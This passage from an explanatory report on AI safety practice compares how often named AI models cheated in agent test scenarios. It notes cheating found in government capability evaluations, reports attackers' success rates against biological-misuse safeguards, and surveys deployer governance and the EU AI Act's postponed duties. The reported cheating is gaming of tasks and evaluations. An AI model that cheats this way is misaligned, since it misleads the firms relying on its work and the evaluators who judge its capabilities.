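| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The seven best results all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had worked with METR on its model evaluations. Outside testing may help reduce cheating, or companies that care about cheating may just be more likely to invite testers.

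Whether a company has published a framework is a poor predictor of its results. The models with the two highest rates come from companies that have frameworks, and Google's models range from 8 to 63 percent. Most frameworks concentrate on catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a company can follow its framework and still sell an agent that cheats at bookkeeping. The gap between Google and OpenAI is smaller on Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, where attackers got past Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards in 6.2 percent of attempts and past GPT-6.2 Astra's in 2.9 percent.

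Twenty-five scenarios are too few to predict how often a model would cheat at a particular firm, and Gray Swan has a commercial interest because it sells security services. But the problem is well established. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, which weakens the other tests that developers' frameworks rely on.

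### Firms that deploy AI

Evidence about organisations that deploy AI comes mostly from surveys of managers, often by companies that sell advice or security software. In a July 2024 McKinsey survey, 27 percent of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees reviewed everything it produced before use. About as many said employees checked a fifth of the output or less. A year later, respondents said their organisations were working to reduce four AI-related risks on average, up from two in 2022. Just over half of respondents at organisations using AI said it had caused at least one harm, most often through inaccurate results.

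Security practices are weaker. IBM's 2025 study covered 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Thirteen percent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of that group lacked proper controls on who could use it. Sixty-three percent of the organisations either had no policy for governing AI or were still writing one. The organisations in the study are probably more careless than average, since all of them had been breached.

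Security staff worry most about AI agents, because agents take actions as well as answer questions. Deloitte surveyed more than 3,000 business leaders in August and September 2025. Nearly three quarters expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21 percent had a mature system for governing them. In a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, the average organisation was monitoring 47 percent of its agents.

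Hardly any of these practices help a firm right away. Checking every document uses up some of the time AI saved, and a log of what an agent did is useful only after something goes wrong. A deployer may also bear little of the loss when its agent harms a customer or another company, so, like a maker of insecure cameras, it has little incentive to prevent the harm. The incentive to report incidents is weaker still. Most deployers have no duty to report an AI failure to anyone, and there is no official count of failures from which to calculate the share they report.

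### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing several of them, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026.

| Duty | Who must comply | Original date | Date after postponement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on uses such as scoring people's social behaviour | Developers and deployers | February 2025 | No change |
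| Documentation, plus risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful models | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Human oversight, records and monitoring for high-risk uses such as hiring | Developers and deployers | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| The same for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | Developers and deployers | August 2027 | August 2028 |

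The EU AI Act's duties for a few model developers took effect on time, but those that would change the routines of thousands of firms were postponed by 12 to 16 months. The Commission argued that the technical standards firms needed to comply were not ready. Missing complements like these had also delayed smart meters and emergency-call units in cars. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, so deployers will have had more than six and a half years' notice before they must put a trained person in charge of a high-risk system. Colorado passed a law with similar aims in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect.

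Laws for AI developers have mostly made existing practice compulsory. California's law of January 2026 requires safety frameworks that the largest companies had already published. Several developers had also signed a voluntary European code of practice by August 2025, although Meta refused. Laws for deployers were meant to create the practice, as New York's seat belt law did, but they have not yet been able to do so.

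### Whether slow deployment buys time

If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, firms and regulators might have time to put safeguards in place. But safeguards might also arrive late no matter how quickly AI spreads.

The number of unprotected firms depends on both speeds:

unprotected share = share of firms using AI × share of those without the safeguard

Suppose 20 percent of firms use AI and 30 percent of those check its work properly. Then 14 percent of all firms (0.2 × 0.7) use AI without properly checking its work. If use rises to 60 percent of firms while proper checking rises to 60 percent of users, that share grows to 24 percent, even though the rate of checking has doubled. If use rises more slowly, reaching only 30 percent in the same period, and checking still rises to 60 percent of users, the share falls to 12 percent.

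The example assumes that safeguards spread at the same speed however quickly AI use grows. If firms adopt them mainly after something goes wrong, slower use means fewer failures to learn from, so the safeguards arrive later too. The dates fit this second assumption better. Audits were only an idea before the failures of 2026, and a deadline for them was set afterwards. European deployers had two years' notice of their duties, but near the end of that period legislators agreed to postpone them, while the share of British businesses using AI doubled in one year.

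Safeguards have also lagged where deployment was fastest. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's new code in May 2026, five months before METR's team formally started work there with employee-like access. The lag was much shorter than for seat belts or device passwords, though, and the companies closed part of it without a law requiring it. The evidence suggests that safety practices trail deployment by months or a few years among developers, and by a longer but unknown time among deployers.

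Developers could shorten the delay for everyone else by building safeguards into their models, much as hosting companies switched on encryption for websites whose owners did nothing. A firm that moves from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra gets an agent that cheats far less often, and it doesn't have to train staff or write a policy. But the firm has to know about the difference, and the cheating figures became public only in December 2026. It must also still decide which payments an agent may make, who reviews them, and whom to tell when one goes wrong.
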